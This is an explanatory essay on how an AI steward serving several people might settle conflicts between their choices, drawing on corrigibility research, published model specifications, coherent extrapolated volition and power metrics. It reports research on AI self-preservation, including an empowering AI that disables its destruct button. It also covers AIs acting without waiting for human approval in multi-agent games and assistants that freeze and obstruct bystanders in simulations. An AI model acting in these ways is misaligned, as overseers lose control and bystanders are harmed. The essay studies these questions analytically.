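# How an AI steward should settle conflicts between people's autonomy

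## The steward's problem and four disputes to test answers on

An AI steward is an AI system with the power to allocate something among several people or to decide whose choice takes effect. It might set the heating in a shared house or, with higher stakes, assign flats from a waiting list. People generally want such a system to respect their autonomy, which means governing their own lives by their own choices. Eventually, though, a steward will be able to carry out one person's choice only by overriding another's, and it will need a way to decide between them.

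A steward's principals are the people whose instructions it should follow. Bystanders are the other people it affects. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same distinction for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. When Claude negotiates on someone's behalf, that person is a principal and the other party is not. Claude should still be honest and considerate toward the other party, without representing their interests.

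Work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, often assumes either a single user or the whole of humanity. Miller (2022), in *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, pointed to the cases in between, such as a household robot that serves a mother, a father, an impulsive teenager, a curious toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. The robot cannot please all five all the time. One reader replied that the world could improve in ways that would please almost everyone, and that designers should build AI to make those improvements and stop worrying about the impossible ones. That is decent advice, but it doesn't settle what the robot should do when the teenager wants the music on and the grandparent wants it off. Such conflicts already happen. In interviews reported in *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025), a study of AI in shared homes, one participant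 complained that the AI no longer worked right for them because a sister kept changing the settings.

### Why "respect everyone's choices" gives no instruction

Taken literally, the instruction is to make each person's choice take effect. When the choices are compatible, the steward knows exactly what to do. When they conflict, every available action breaks the instruction for somebody, and the instruction includes no ranking of these breaches. Doing nothing also breaks it, because if the robot leaves the music on, only the teenager's choice takes effect.

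*Harness-MU* (2026), a design for AI agents with several users, describes a very simple conflict in which one user requires a text to end with "Yours sincerely" and another requires "Best regards". The design gives each user a fixed authority number, 10 for the first and 4 for the second. The AI must follow the user with the higher number, and it follows the other only where their demands are compatible. This rule always produces an answer, but the answer depends entirely on the ranking. Swapping the two numbers would reverse the result without showing any more or less respect for the users' choices.

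*An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026), which represents moral situations as links between someone who acts and someone on the receiving end, uses the term "stakeholder intersection" for this same pattern, in which two parties demand opposite actions from the same AI. Its remedies include splitting the decision into stages when the AI cannot meet its obligations at the same time, and adding a human review when they conflict structurally. These will help in many real cases, but they don't help much with the letter, since no sequence of stages gives a text two endings. A human reviewer may have a better right to choose than the AI has, but would still need a reason for choosing one phrase over the other. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) argues that settling conflicts between principals is not purely technical, because it involves choosing whose interests come first.

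### What "autonomy" can mean

The other half of the problem is that "autonomy" can mean at least three different things, and a steward can supply one while withholding the others. Suppose a steward manages a man's weekends.

Autonomy can mean having one's preferences met. The steward knows that he likes early walks and dislikes crowds, so it books a quiet trail for eight o'clock, and he gets the Saturday he would have wanted.

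It can also mean having options. Here the steward keeps the car charged and the afternoon free, so that he can drive to the coast or visit his brother, whichever he feels like. This is called power, or in some papers empowerment: a person's ability to reach many different goals, whichever they turn out to have. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give a way to measure it. For each possible goal, their measure takes the probability that the person would reach it, reduced a little for delay. It squares these figures, adds them up, and takes the logarithm to base 2, which gives a result in bits. Leaving delay aside, someone who can reach any of eight goals for certain has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. Someone with only an even chance at each of the eight has log₂ (8 × ¼) = 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham intend the squaring to make unreliable options count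 for much less, so that a choice between two certain outcomes is worth more than a choice between two outcomes that each have an even chance.

Autonomy can also mean deciding for oneself, so that what matters is who made the choice. The steward asks the man what he wants to do and books the crowded beach if he picks it. One participant interviewed for *Plural Voices, Single Agent* said of an AI system, "It scheduled my day without asking me first." That complaint makes sense even if the schedule was excellent.

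Askell and colleagues come closest to this last reading when they ask Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions "about things within their own life and purview". The phrase works well for one person alone, but with two people, most of the difficulty is in deciding what falls within each person's purview. A teenager's music, for example, is the teenager's own business until the grandparent can hear it through the wall.

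### Zero-sum conflict and scarcity

A conflict is zero-sum here if every change that is better for one party is worse for the other. Game theorists usually use a stricter definition, in which one side's gain exactly equals the other's loss. If the only alternative to the present arrangement would leave one neighbour worse off by 10 and the other better off by 50, the conflict is zero-sum in the looser sense, even though the amounts differ.

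Scarcity, unlike zero-sum conflict, means only that people together want more of a thing than there is. Two drivers who share one parking space face scarcity, but if one works days and the other works nights, each can have the space whenever they are at home. The letter is a zero-sum conflict without scarcity. There are plenty of closing phrases, but if those two are the only options, any switch that pleases one user disappoints the other. A steward that confuses scarcity with zero-sum conflict will assume that someone has to lose in cases where nobody does.

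*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) measures conflict in a group as the probability that two people drawn at random hold incompatible goals on a given matter. In a household of five where three want the thermostat at 21 degrees and two want it at 18, 6 of the 10 possible pairs disagree, so the score is 0.6. To combine several matters, the paper weights each pair's conflict by the square root of the product of how much each person cares about the matter, so a pair adds nothing if either person does not care at all. Each matter has its own score, so the measure can record that the same two people agree about the rent and disagree about the heating.

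The score measures how common the clashes are, but a steward can't use it to decide who should give way. Choices can also be incompatible without the conflict being zero-sum. The thermostat can't be set to 21 and 18 at once, but a small heater in one bedroom might suit all five people better than either setting.

### Two kinds of design

Designers have two broad approaches to building a steward that takes people's choices seriously. A volition-respecting design aims at what people want, would want on reflection, or are able to achieve. In an assistance game, the AI starts out uncertain about a person's goals and learns them by interacting with the person. Coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal, aims at what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Heitzig and Potham don't have the AI guess people's goals, because goals change and an observer cannot reliably identify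 them. Their system needs a model of how people would act if they had a given goal, but no belief about which goal they have. It tries to increase people's power, giving the most weight to those who have least. In their analysis, a system that empowers people won't always obey them. It will usually leave a pause button working, but in most cases it will disable a button that destroys it, because people who depend on its help would lose that help for good if it were destroyed.

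A corrigible system helps its principals direct, correct and stop it, and does not act on its own view of what is best. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents corrigibility as an "amoral" target because the designer only has to keep the system open to correction, modification and shutdown, not write down the whole of human morality. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, would make this the system's one overriding aim. In one of their examples, a principal tells the AI to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the AI gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. They count this as a failure because the AI was pursuing something other than its principal's control. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* limits a corrigible agent's deference to legitimate principals and describes an agent that follows any instruction, even a malicious one, as merely submissive.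 Potham and Harms assume a designated principal and leave systems with several principals to later research.

Companies mix the two approaches. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, OpenAI announced a new version of its public description of how its models should behave. One of its five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That sounds volition-respecting, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", and reports a new section on supporting oversight, correction and shutdown. On OpenAI's account, the model may point out that a user could come to regret an angry email, but it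 may not treat this forecast as a decision the user has already made.

Neither approach settles a dispute between two people without a further rule. A corrigible steward whose two principals give opposite orders needs a rule for whose order counts. Even precise knowledge of what each person wants may not give a volition-respecting steward a way to weigh one person's wants against the other's. Heitzig and Potham do include such a rule, which gives extra weight to people with little power, but they had to choose that weighting, and they acknowledge that so strong an aversion to inequality may look extreme.

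### The four disputes

Four small disputes make it possible to compare rules by the answers they give. The numbers below do not change.

| Dispute | What the steward decides | One party | The other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | How to divide 100 units | Ana can use up to 100 | Ben can use up to 40 |
| Noise | Whether evening practice goes ahead | Mia: practice is worth 60 a week | Noor, her neighbour: quiet is worth 90 a week |
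| Flat | Who gets the one accessible flat | Ivo reports a value of 70 and has one other home open to him | Jun reports a value of 90, has two other homes available and has waited longer |
| Estate | Who gets the piano, the car and the cabin | Rosa values them at 60, 10 and 30 | Sam values them at 20, 30 and 50 |

In the water dispute, each unit is worth 1 to whoever uses it. Ana and Ben could use 140 units between them, but there are only 100. The steward can divide the supply in any proportion, and adding up the benefits doesn't help it choose, because every division that wastes nothing totals 100. The steward also can't tell from these numbers why Ana can use so much more than Ben. She might have more land, or her pipes might leak.

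In the noise dispute, the steward has nothing to allocate. Mia does something in her own home and Noor hears it in hers, so each can say the dispute is about her own evening. Noor is a bystander if the steward runs only Mia's flat, but both are principals if it runs the whole building. Noor's figure is larger, though the two figures may not be on the same scale.

The flat suits someone who cannot manage stairs, and only one applicant can have it. Jun reports the higher value and has waited longer, but Ivo has fewer places to go if he loses. The steward has only their word for the 70 and the 90, and either might have inflated the figure to get the flat.

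Rosa and Sam are heirs to a piano, a car and a cabin, and the piano can't be divided. Each spread 100 points over the three items, with Rosa giving the piano 60 and Sam giving it 20. Rosa's 60 points show how much she values the piano relative to the car and the cabin. They don't show that she cares about it three times as much as Sam does, because each heir gets 100 points however little they care about the estate.

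Philosophers and economists have developed four kinds of answer to such disputes. Neutrality means that the steward may not favour one way of life over another, so it may not rule for Mia on the grounds that music is finer than silence. The harm principle, which goes back to John Stuart Mill, is that people may do as they choose unless they harm someone else. The Pareto criterion is that a change should be approved if it makes someone better off and no one worse off (a Pareto improvement). Bargaining rules are used to pick one of the possible divisions, starting from what each party would get if they reached no agreement and no one ruled between them.

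## Deciding whom the steward answers to

Before a steward can apply any of these rules, its designer has to decide whose instructions it will follow and what it owes to the other people it affects. This choice can nearly settle the noise dispute. A steward that answers only to Mia will schedule practice every evening if she asks, while one that also answers to Noor has two contradictory orders.

### One principal

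Corrigibility gives fairly clear guidance when the steward has a single principal. Potham and Harms want an AI to accept shutdown and changes to its goals without resistance, to make its reasoning and flaws easy to see, and to ask for advice before it does anything irreversible or ambiguous. If the principal asks the AI to maximise a company's profits, the AI should first ask over what period and by what methods, and make sure the principal can change or stop the plan later.

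The same reasoning covers some cases where nobody has given an order. In another of their examples, the AI finds the refrigerator door open. The principal may have wanted the food warm, but they can still warm it later. If they left the door open by mistake, the food may spoil, and nobody can undo that. So the AI shuts the door and tells the principal.

This works because only one person's corrections count. Suppose two people own the refrigerator, and one wants the door open while the other wants it shut. Whatever the AI does, one owner's correction fails. Asking them for advice doesn't help, because they give conflicting answers. An instruction to keep "the principal" in control is incomplete here, just as "give it to the owner" is incomplete for a jointly owned car.

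### Five votes and the latest command

Even with one principal, an AI needs a rule for commands given at different times. The natural rule is that a command stays in force until a later one contradicts it. If a man asks his household robot to water the plants every day, and a few days later asks it to order groceries, it should do both. If he then tells it to stop watering, he has presumably changed his mind, and it should stop.

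Obeying the latest command goes wrong when a robot serves a group. If five housemates vote in turn on whether the robot should do A or B, and the votes come in the order AAAAB, the robot treats each vote as a correction of the one before. It therefore does B, which only one housemate wanted. With the same votes in reverse order, it would do A. If the order were random, the lone B voter would go last, and so win, one time in five. But the order wouldn't stay random for long, because once the housemates notice how the robot works, each has a reason to wait until the others have finished.

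If one person had said A four times and then B, the steward would be right to do B, perhaps after checking, because people have the authority to overrule their own earlier decisions. The fifth housemate has no authority to overrule the other four.

The steward could instead treat the five votes as a single decision by opening a voting period, ignoring the order of votes within it, and letting the result replace earlier results. Somebody would still have to decide when a period opens and how many people must take part. If the four people who voted for A go away for the weekend and the fifth calls a new vote, the latest decision is B, by one vote to none. The steward also needs a rule for combining the votes within a period.

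### Five ways to combine instructions

The table compares five candidates on the housemates' vote and on the noise dispute, with Mia and Noor both as principals.

| Rule | Four want A, one wants B | Mia and Noor | Who can exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | A | A tie | A bloc that always votes together |
| Ranked authority | Whatever the top-ranked person wants | Whoever ranks higher wins | The top-ranked person, and whoever sets the ranks |
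| Unanimity | No change | No change | Anyone who likes things as they are |
| Pausing | Neither, until they agree | No practice, until they agree | Anyone who gains from delay |
| Separate areas | Depends on whose area it is | Depends on whose area the sound is in | Whoever describes their own area most broadly |

Majority voting can't decide any of the four disputes, since each has only two parties. Adding voters would break the ties, but the new voters would have little at stake. Neighbours at the far end of the building might vote for Mia's practice because they like the idea of music and will never hear it. In a house of five, a steward that applied majority rule correctly could still let three people who always vote together give the other two every unpleasant chore.

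*Harness-MU* uses ranked authority, which avoids ties and is easy to predict. But rank applies even when the higher-ranked person has little at stake. If Noor outranks Mia, Noor can stop the practice even on evenings when she is out.

Requiring unanimity or pausing the disputed activity can favour one side while people disagree, though both may look more respectful because the steward never overrules an objection. Under unanimity, Mia can keep practising every evening if she already does so, by refusing to agree to a change, and Noor can likewise keep the building quiet if it starts out quiet. Pausing the practice gives Noor quiet worth 90 a week to her for as long as she declines to settle, while Mia loses 60 a week. If the steward in the water dispute closes the supply until Ana and Ben agree, Ana risks losing up to 100 units and Ben only 40, so on those figures Ben can hold out more easily.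 A pause is easier to defend where delay does little harm, as might be true of the cabin in the estate.

Giving each person a separate area of authority probably works for most of daily life. Mia controls her lights, Noor controls her heating, and everyone chooses their own bedtime. Disputes are then about where the areas end, like the one between Mia and Noor.

A reasonable design would combine these rules. By default, each principal could decide within a separate area, and they could decide jointly where their areas overlap. If they couldn't agree, there could be a short pause, then a ruling by someone they had chosen in advance. This would block the crudest exploits, such as waiting to speak last or stalling indefinitely.

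### One AI for each person

Designers could avoid the problem of several principals by giving each person their own AI, which could then be fully corrigible to that person. But the people would still be in conflict, and no single system would take orders from all of them.

*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) describes two engineers, Alice and Bob, whose coding agents can edit the same files. Alice's agent sets out to fix a bug in the login code while Bob's reorganises that code to remove duplication. If both agents worked for Alice, she could settle the conflict herself. But neither engineer has authority over the other's agent, so they need an agreement between themselves, a policy they accepted beforehand, or an arbiter they both recognise.

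MPAC is a set of rules for messages between such agents. In its stricter mode, an agent must announce what it plans to do, and which files or other resources it will touch, before it acts. A coordinating program checks the plans for overlaps and issues a conflict report when it finds one. The plans' owners or an arbiter can resolve the conflict, and if they don't, a participant can escalate it. If nobody settles it within a time limit, the coordinator blocks new changes to the contested part.

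Qian and colleagues tested the protocol on a code review by three agents. The total time fell from about 132 seconds, when a human mediated between the agents one at a time, to about 27. The agents spent about as long on their own decisions as before, so nearly all the saving came from less waiting. That is a good result for coordination, but the test didn't measure whether the settlements were fair. Like any pause, the freeze can also be exploited by someone who likes the code as it is. Their agent could announce a broad plan, dispute every overlap and wait for the time limit to pass.

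Separate AIs can also make each other less corrigible. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) starts from a standard model in which an AI can act at once, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. An AI that is unsure whether its action would help or harm has a reason to wait, because the human can stop a harmful action. If its beliefs about the action's value are normally distributed, the AI prefers to wait when the size of the expected value is below σ²/(2β), where σ² is the variance of its beliefs and β measures how unreliable it thinks the human's judgement is. With a variance of 9 and β = 1, the threshold is 4.5, so an AI that expects a value of 2 waits. If β rises to 3, the threshold falls to 1.5 and the same AI acts without asking.

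A second AI changes the calculation. In the main example, two nations each have an AI that monitors cyber threats, and a crisis begins. The first AI's payoffs are as follows, and the second AI's are symmetrical.

| First AI | Second AI acts | Second AI waits | Second AI is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Waits | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Is off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the second AI is off, the first gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it counts as corrigible on its own. If the second waits, the first again does best by waiting, and both then get 6. But if the second acts, the first gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting. It is therefore stable for both to wait or for both to act, since neither AI would gain by changing its choice alone. Agrawal and colleagues call a group incorrigible if it has any stable outcome in which the AIs act instead of waiting.

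The numbers are illustrative, and even with them the bad outcome isn't inevitable. If the first AI is sure that the second won't switch off, and thinks it will act with probability p, acting is worth 4 − p and waiting is worth 6 − 4p. Acting is better only when p is above two thirds. Still, two AIs that each expect the other to rush could both stop asking their humans. This could happen if Ivo's AI and Jun's AI each expected the other to apply for the accessible flat before checking with its principal. A rule that speed gives no advantage would remove much of the pressure to rush, but Ivo and Jun, or the housing office, would have to agree on it first.

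### The developers' published rules

OpenAI ranks the parties its models answer to and calls this ranking the chain of command. According to Newsroom America's summary of the October 2026 Model Spec, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers who build applications direct the model within them, and users direct it subject to both. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), already separated root-level rules from user-level and guideline-level defaults, which users or developers could override.

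Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found the hierarchy essentially unchanged. Root-level instructions come only from the Spec. A user can override a user-level principle with an explicit instruction, while a guideline is a weaker default that can be overridden without one.

The chain of command ranks roles, with OpenAI first, then the developer, then the user. If Ana and Ben are both users of a water-sharing application, they have the same rank. The developer could add a rule, such as an equal split or obedience to whoever pays for the account, and that rule would take priority over what either of them asks for. The developer may therefore decide between Ana and Ben without having met them.

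OpenAI has good reason not to let third parties give the model orders. Under the 2025 version, it was an error for the model to follow malicious instructions hidden in a website, and Mowshowitz lists manipulation by third parties among the risks in the new version. Noor is also a third party if Mia's AI hears her complain through the wall. The AI needn't obey her, but her complaint is good evidence of how the practice affects her.

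Under the Spec, the model is meant to consider people like Noor. Newsroom America describes a duty to account for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and a value called care, which includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected and respect for social norms. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI moved a related protection, the principle "Control and communicate side effects", from root level down to user level, so a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz was sorry to see this, but relays an assessment by Anthropic's Claude Opus that the change makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. If a user did override the principle, the model's other duties to third parties would still apply.

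According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on character and less on rules than OpenAI's Model Spec does. The two treat third parties similarly, at least in the constitution's guidance on negotiation. Models don't necessarily behave as either document describes. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in production "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

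A purely corrigible design gives bystanders less protection. Potham and Harms propose a test in which the principal tells the AI how to treat other people, for instance to be helpful, harmless and honest with them, and later gives conflicting instructions. The AI passes if it drops the earlier ones. They do want technical limits that block certain harmful actions whatever the principal orders. Where those limits don't apply, bystanders depend on the principal's good will, and even a decent principal may not notice what the AI is doing to them.

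### What an assistant can do to bystanders

An assistant can harm bystanders without anyone having ordered it to. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using a simulation with an assistant, a user and a bystander. They measured a person's power by how much that person's actions influence what happens next. They calculated this as the mutual information between the person's actions and the state a few steps later, which is how much knowing the actions tells an observer about that state. If someone is equally likely to make any of four moves and each leads to a different square, the mutual information is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If a box blocks every move, it is 0. Heitzig and Potham's measure, by contrast, depends on which goals a person can reach.

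An assistant disempowers a bystander, on their definition, if the bystander's power over the whole run is lower with the trained assistant than with a reference assistant:

disempowerment = bystander's power under the reference − bystander's power under the trained assistant

The reference in the experiments was an assistant that moved at random. Training ignored the bystander's power, which the researchers measured only afterwards. A theorem in the paper gives a sufficient condition for harm to the bystander. Suppose the trained assistant takes 10 more actions than the reference that help the user but reduce the bystander's power by at least 0.3 each. These extra actions reduce the bystander's power by at least 3 in total, so the bystander ends up worse off than with the reference if the assistant's other effects restore less than that.

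The simulated world was a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked toward a goal square, and a new goal appeared when they reached it. Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability. They trained some assistants to increase the user's power and others to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost power.

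| What the assistant could do | Increase the user's power | Help with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made no statistically significant difference for the two weaker assistants but a large one for the two stronger assistants, even though the layouts were the same. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal, which freezing the bystander removed. The power-increasing assistant calculated the user's prospects as if the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze anyone. The more capable assistants didn't always do more harm, which is mildly encouraging for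 designers who choose the objective well.

The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another built a narrow gap out of boxes and stayed in it. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant left the box there because the user would never need that corner. A rule against actively obstructing people would not cover this last case. The measure can't show whether the assistant had a duty to free the bystander.

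The percentages don't estimate how often a household steward would harm the neighbours. The program that generated the layouts boxed the user in at the start and kept the remaining boxes off the bystander's path, so the user needed a lot of help and the bystander often had freedom to lose. The simulated people planned routes but never complained, adapted to the assistant or made a deal, as real neighbours can. The percentages also count any loss of power, whether or not the person wanted the lost options or had a right to them. If Mia's steward locks her front door at night, for example, it reduces what everyone else in the building can do, but nobody should object.

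Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's power. They ran it on 110 other layouts. In 106 of these, an assistant that maximised only the user's power had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's power in 52 per cent of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also increased the bystander's success in reaching goals, but the user reached significantly fewer. Someone who bought the assistant would notice that and might reasonably object that it was helping the bystander at their expense.

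The sum weighted the two people equally, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for what the weights should be. Their method also requires the assistant to know which actions each bystander can take. That is easy on a grid with one bystander, but a steward that runs a building would have to find this out for every neighbour.

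## Finding out what each person stands to lose

Yang and colleagues gave the user and the bystander equal weight because they had no better figure. To do better, a steward would have to know how much each person loses when a decision goes against them. It could ask people what they want, infer it from their behaviour, or estimate what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Or it could ignore what they want and count the options they would still have. These methods can give different results. On the figures for the accessible flat, adding up stated values favours Jun, while counting options favours Ivo.

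### Adding up preferences

The simplest method is to give the flat to whoever reports the higher value, which is Jun, and to stop Mia's practice because Noor's 90 exceeds her 60. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports something like this. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out the argument before criticising it. If people's preferences obey the standard axioms of expected utility theory, then utility numbers can represent them. Suppose the AI's preferences obey the axioms too, and it prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Its utility for an outcome x must then be a weighted sum of the people's utilities:

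U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Harsanyi also argued that the weights should be equal, because someone with an equal chance of being any of these people would choose the option with the highest average utility.

Mia's and Noor's utilities have no common unit. If the steward doubles every number in a person's utility function, the function still represents the same choices. Doubling Mia's figures makes her practice worth 120, so her claim now outweighs Noor's, although nothing about Mia has changed. To weight the two women equally, the steward has to know that one of Mia's points matters as much as one of Noor's, and it can't learn that from their choices alone. Asking what each would pay gives a common unit, but then a rich neighbour's mild irritation can outweigh a poor neighbour's lost sleep.

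People do make such comparisons, and some are easy. If one person avoids a little inconvenience by not wearing a mask and another falls severely ill as a result, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the illness should plainly count for more. That judgement rests on what illness and inconvenience are like, not on utility theory. A steward could likewise ask Noor why quiet is worth 90 to her. If she works nights and sleeps in the evening, that is a much better reason to rule for her than the number.

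The number may also measure the wrong thing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish preferences about one's own welfare from judgements of what is best overall, and distinguish both from the answers a survey collects. If a company asks users whether they would enjoy an AI that writes copyrighted stories, most may say yes, but the company would learn very little from this about whether the AI ought to write them.

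Watching what people do brings other problems. A common model of behaviour makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where a higher β means the person picks the better option more reliably. Real people also make systematic mistakes, such as misjudging small probabilities, which this model treats as random noise. Preferences can also adapt to bad circumstances. If Ivo has learned to expect little after years of rejection, he might report 70 for a flat that would change his life.

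Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have an AI follow standards suited to its role, which the people affected have negotiated or would agree to. A housing steward might put medical need first and waiting time second. This is probably right for a public housing list, since applicants can accept a published criterion without agreeing on how many points a flat is worth. The approach works less well once a dispute has begun, because Jun will argue for waiting time and Ivo for the number of alternatives, each knowing which criterion favours them. Setting the standard in advance is better, but whoever writes it still has to compare people's losses and judge, for example, whether being unable to get past a staircase is worse than spending two more years on a list.

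### Extrapolated volition

In an example from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is to have box B, since he wants the diamond. He proposes that a superintelligent AI should begin by working out the volition of humanity as a whole, and act where people's volitions agree.

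To extrapolate Fred's volition, the AI would start from a detailed model of his mind and ask how his wishes would change under several improvements:

- **He knows more.** He learns where the diamond is and asks for box B.
- **He thinks faster.** He plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but another week's thought would show him a simpler way that he prefers.
- **He is more the person he wishes he were.** He wants to kill Steve, supposedly to protect others but really out of hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow it. The AI leaves the killing out of his volition.
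- **He has grown up further with other people.** The AI models how people would influence one another, since nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.

The AI counts only the desires that Fred would want it to count, and it can rewrite or replace the whole procedure if people would want that.

The AI tracks how far it can trust each prediction. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when Fred might or might not want a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when he would complain whether or not he got the banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present Fred.

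Then the AI looks for coherence, which means strong agreement among many people's clear and predictable wishes, without strong opposition. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might block a minor, muddled one held by 60 per cent. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. When the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down. Yudkowsky had doubts about some of this before the essay was finished, and came to think that the rules on coherence and influence might not belong in the AI's starting procedure, because they could make a poor first design too hard to replace.

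For a household steward, the method is most useful when a conflict rests on a mistake. Perhaps Mia doesn't know that Noor works nights, and would gladly practise at noon if she did. The steward can tell her. Yudkowsky warns against going much further when one human helps another, because our predictions are unreliable and we are too fond of interfering for people's own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept Fred's decision. Yudkowsky thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence, but a system that manages the noise in a block of flats seems much closer to a helpful friend.

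Many disputes would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. Ana and Ben could know everything about irrigation and still want 140 units between them. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, recommends that the AI leave such matters alone. If people agree that they don't want a rogue AI to kill them but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the killing and let them choose their own pizza. That is sensible for pizza, because everyone can order a different one, but the flat stands empty if the steward leaves it alone.

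Arbital's second suggestion covers the case where two people ask for juice and the AI can bring only one kind. The AI should look for a juice they both like. If there isn't one, it should bring a juice that one person likes and the other doesn't mind, and use something like a coin flip to decide who gets the one they like. A coin flip would treat Ivo and Jun equally, but it would ignore the fact that Jun has two other homes to go to. If the steward instead favours the stronger wish, as Yudkowsky's 10 per cent example suggests, it has to compare how strongly different people feel. Extrapolation makes the preferences better informed, but it doesn't provide a common unit for comparing them.

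Yudkowsky admits that the procedure might also go badly for minorities. If 80 per cent of people turned out selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the rest. He still would not build in a bill of rights, because the programmers would then be imposing their own values on humanity. As a safeguard, he suggests a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or stop it.

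A note added to Arbital in 2023 describes a worse danger, which Yudkowsky credits to Thomas Cederborg. Suppose the AI settles disagreements by negotiation and, if the talks fail, picks one participant at random to rule. Suppose also that one per cent of participants sincerely want to torment everyone else. If a good future is worth 1 to the others and torment is worth −100, the expected value of failed talks for them is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would do better to hand over every resource in exchange for being left in peace. A strong preference can deserve extra weight, but if a rule gives it that weight regardless of what the preference is for, people who want to harm others can use the rule to extract concessions from them.

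### Counting what people can do

Heitzig and Potham avoid the problem of comparing wants by comparing abilities. Their measure of one person's power, described earlier for simple cases, is

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The sum runs over every goal the person might have. C is the person's capability for one goal, which is their chance of reaching it, discounted for delay. The exponent ζ (zeta) must be above 1. Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2, which gives the squaring in the earlier examples.

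A second formula combines the people into an aggregate, P:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

This sum runs over people, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula protects those with least power. With ξ = 1, someone with 0 bits adds 1 to the sum, someone with 1 bit adds ½, and someone with 4 bits adds only 1/16. Because of the minus sign, a smaller sum gives a higher P, and the easiest way to shrink the sum is to help whoever has least. If a steward can divide 4 bits of power between two people, it gets these results:

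| Division of 4 bits | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | ¼ + ¼ = 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 and 1 | ⅛ + ½ = 0.625 | about 0.68 |
| 4 and 0 | 1/16 + 1 = 1.0625 | about −0.09 |

A steward that only added up bits would have no preference among the three, but Heitzig and Potham's would choose the equal division. They also expect it to split resources equally, unless concentrating them brings steeply increasing returns. In the water dispute, if every usable unit added the same amount of power, their steward would give Ben the 40 units he can use and Ana the other 60.

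The formula gives special protection to a person's last bit, which is the difference between having two options and having one. Suppose k + 1 people have 1 bit each, so the sum is (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ). If one of them falls to 0 bits, that person's term becomes 1. Gains by the other k people can shrink their terms toward zero but not below it. So if the original sum was at most 1, which means k ≤ 2^ξ − 1, no gains by the others can make up for the loss. This protects the last bit against gains by one other person when ξ = 1, up to three when ξ = 2, and up to seven when ξ = 3.

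At ξ = 1 the protection is weaker than it may sound. Suppose three people have two options each, so the sum is ½ + ½ + ½ = 1.5. If one drops to a single option while the other two rise to five each, the sum falls to 1 + ⅕ + ⅕ = 1.4, and P improves. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) gives ξ = 1 as an example of a value that protects the last bit. A designer who wants to protect one person against the combined gains of everyone else in a building needs a much higher ξ.

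### The flat, counted in homes

To apply the measure to the flat, let each home that a person can certainly have count as one goal, and let ξ = 1.

| Who gets the flat | Ivo's homes | Jun's homes | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivo | 2 (1 bit) | 2 (1 bit) | ½ + ½ = 1 | 0 |
| Jun | 1 (0 bits) | 3 (about 1.58 bits) | 1 + ⅓ ≈ 1.33 | about −0.42 |

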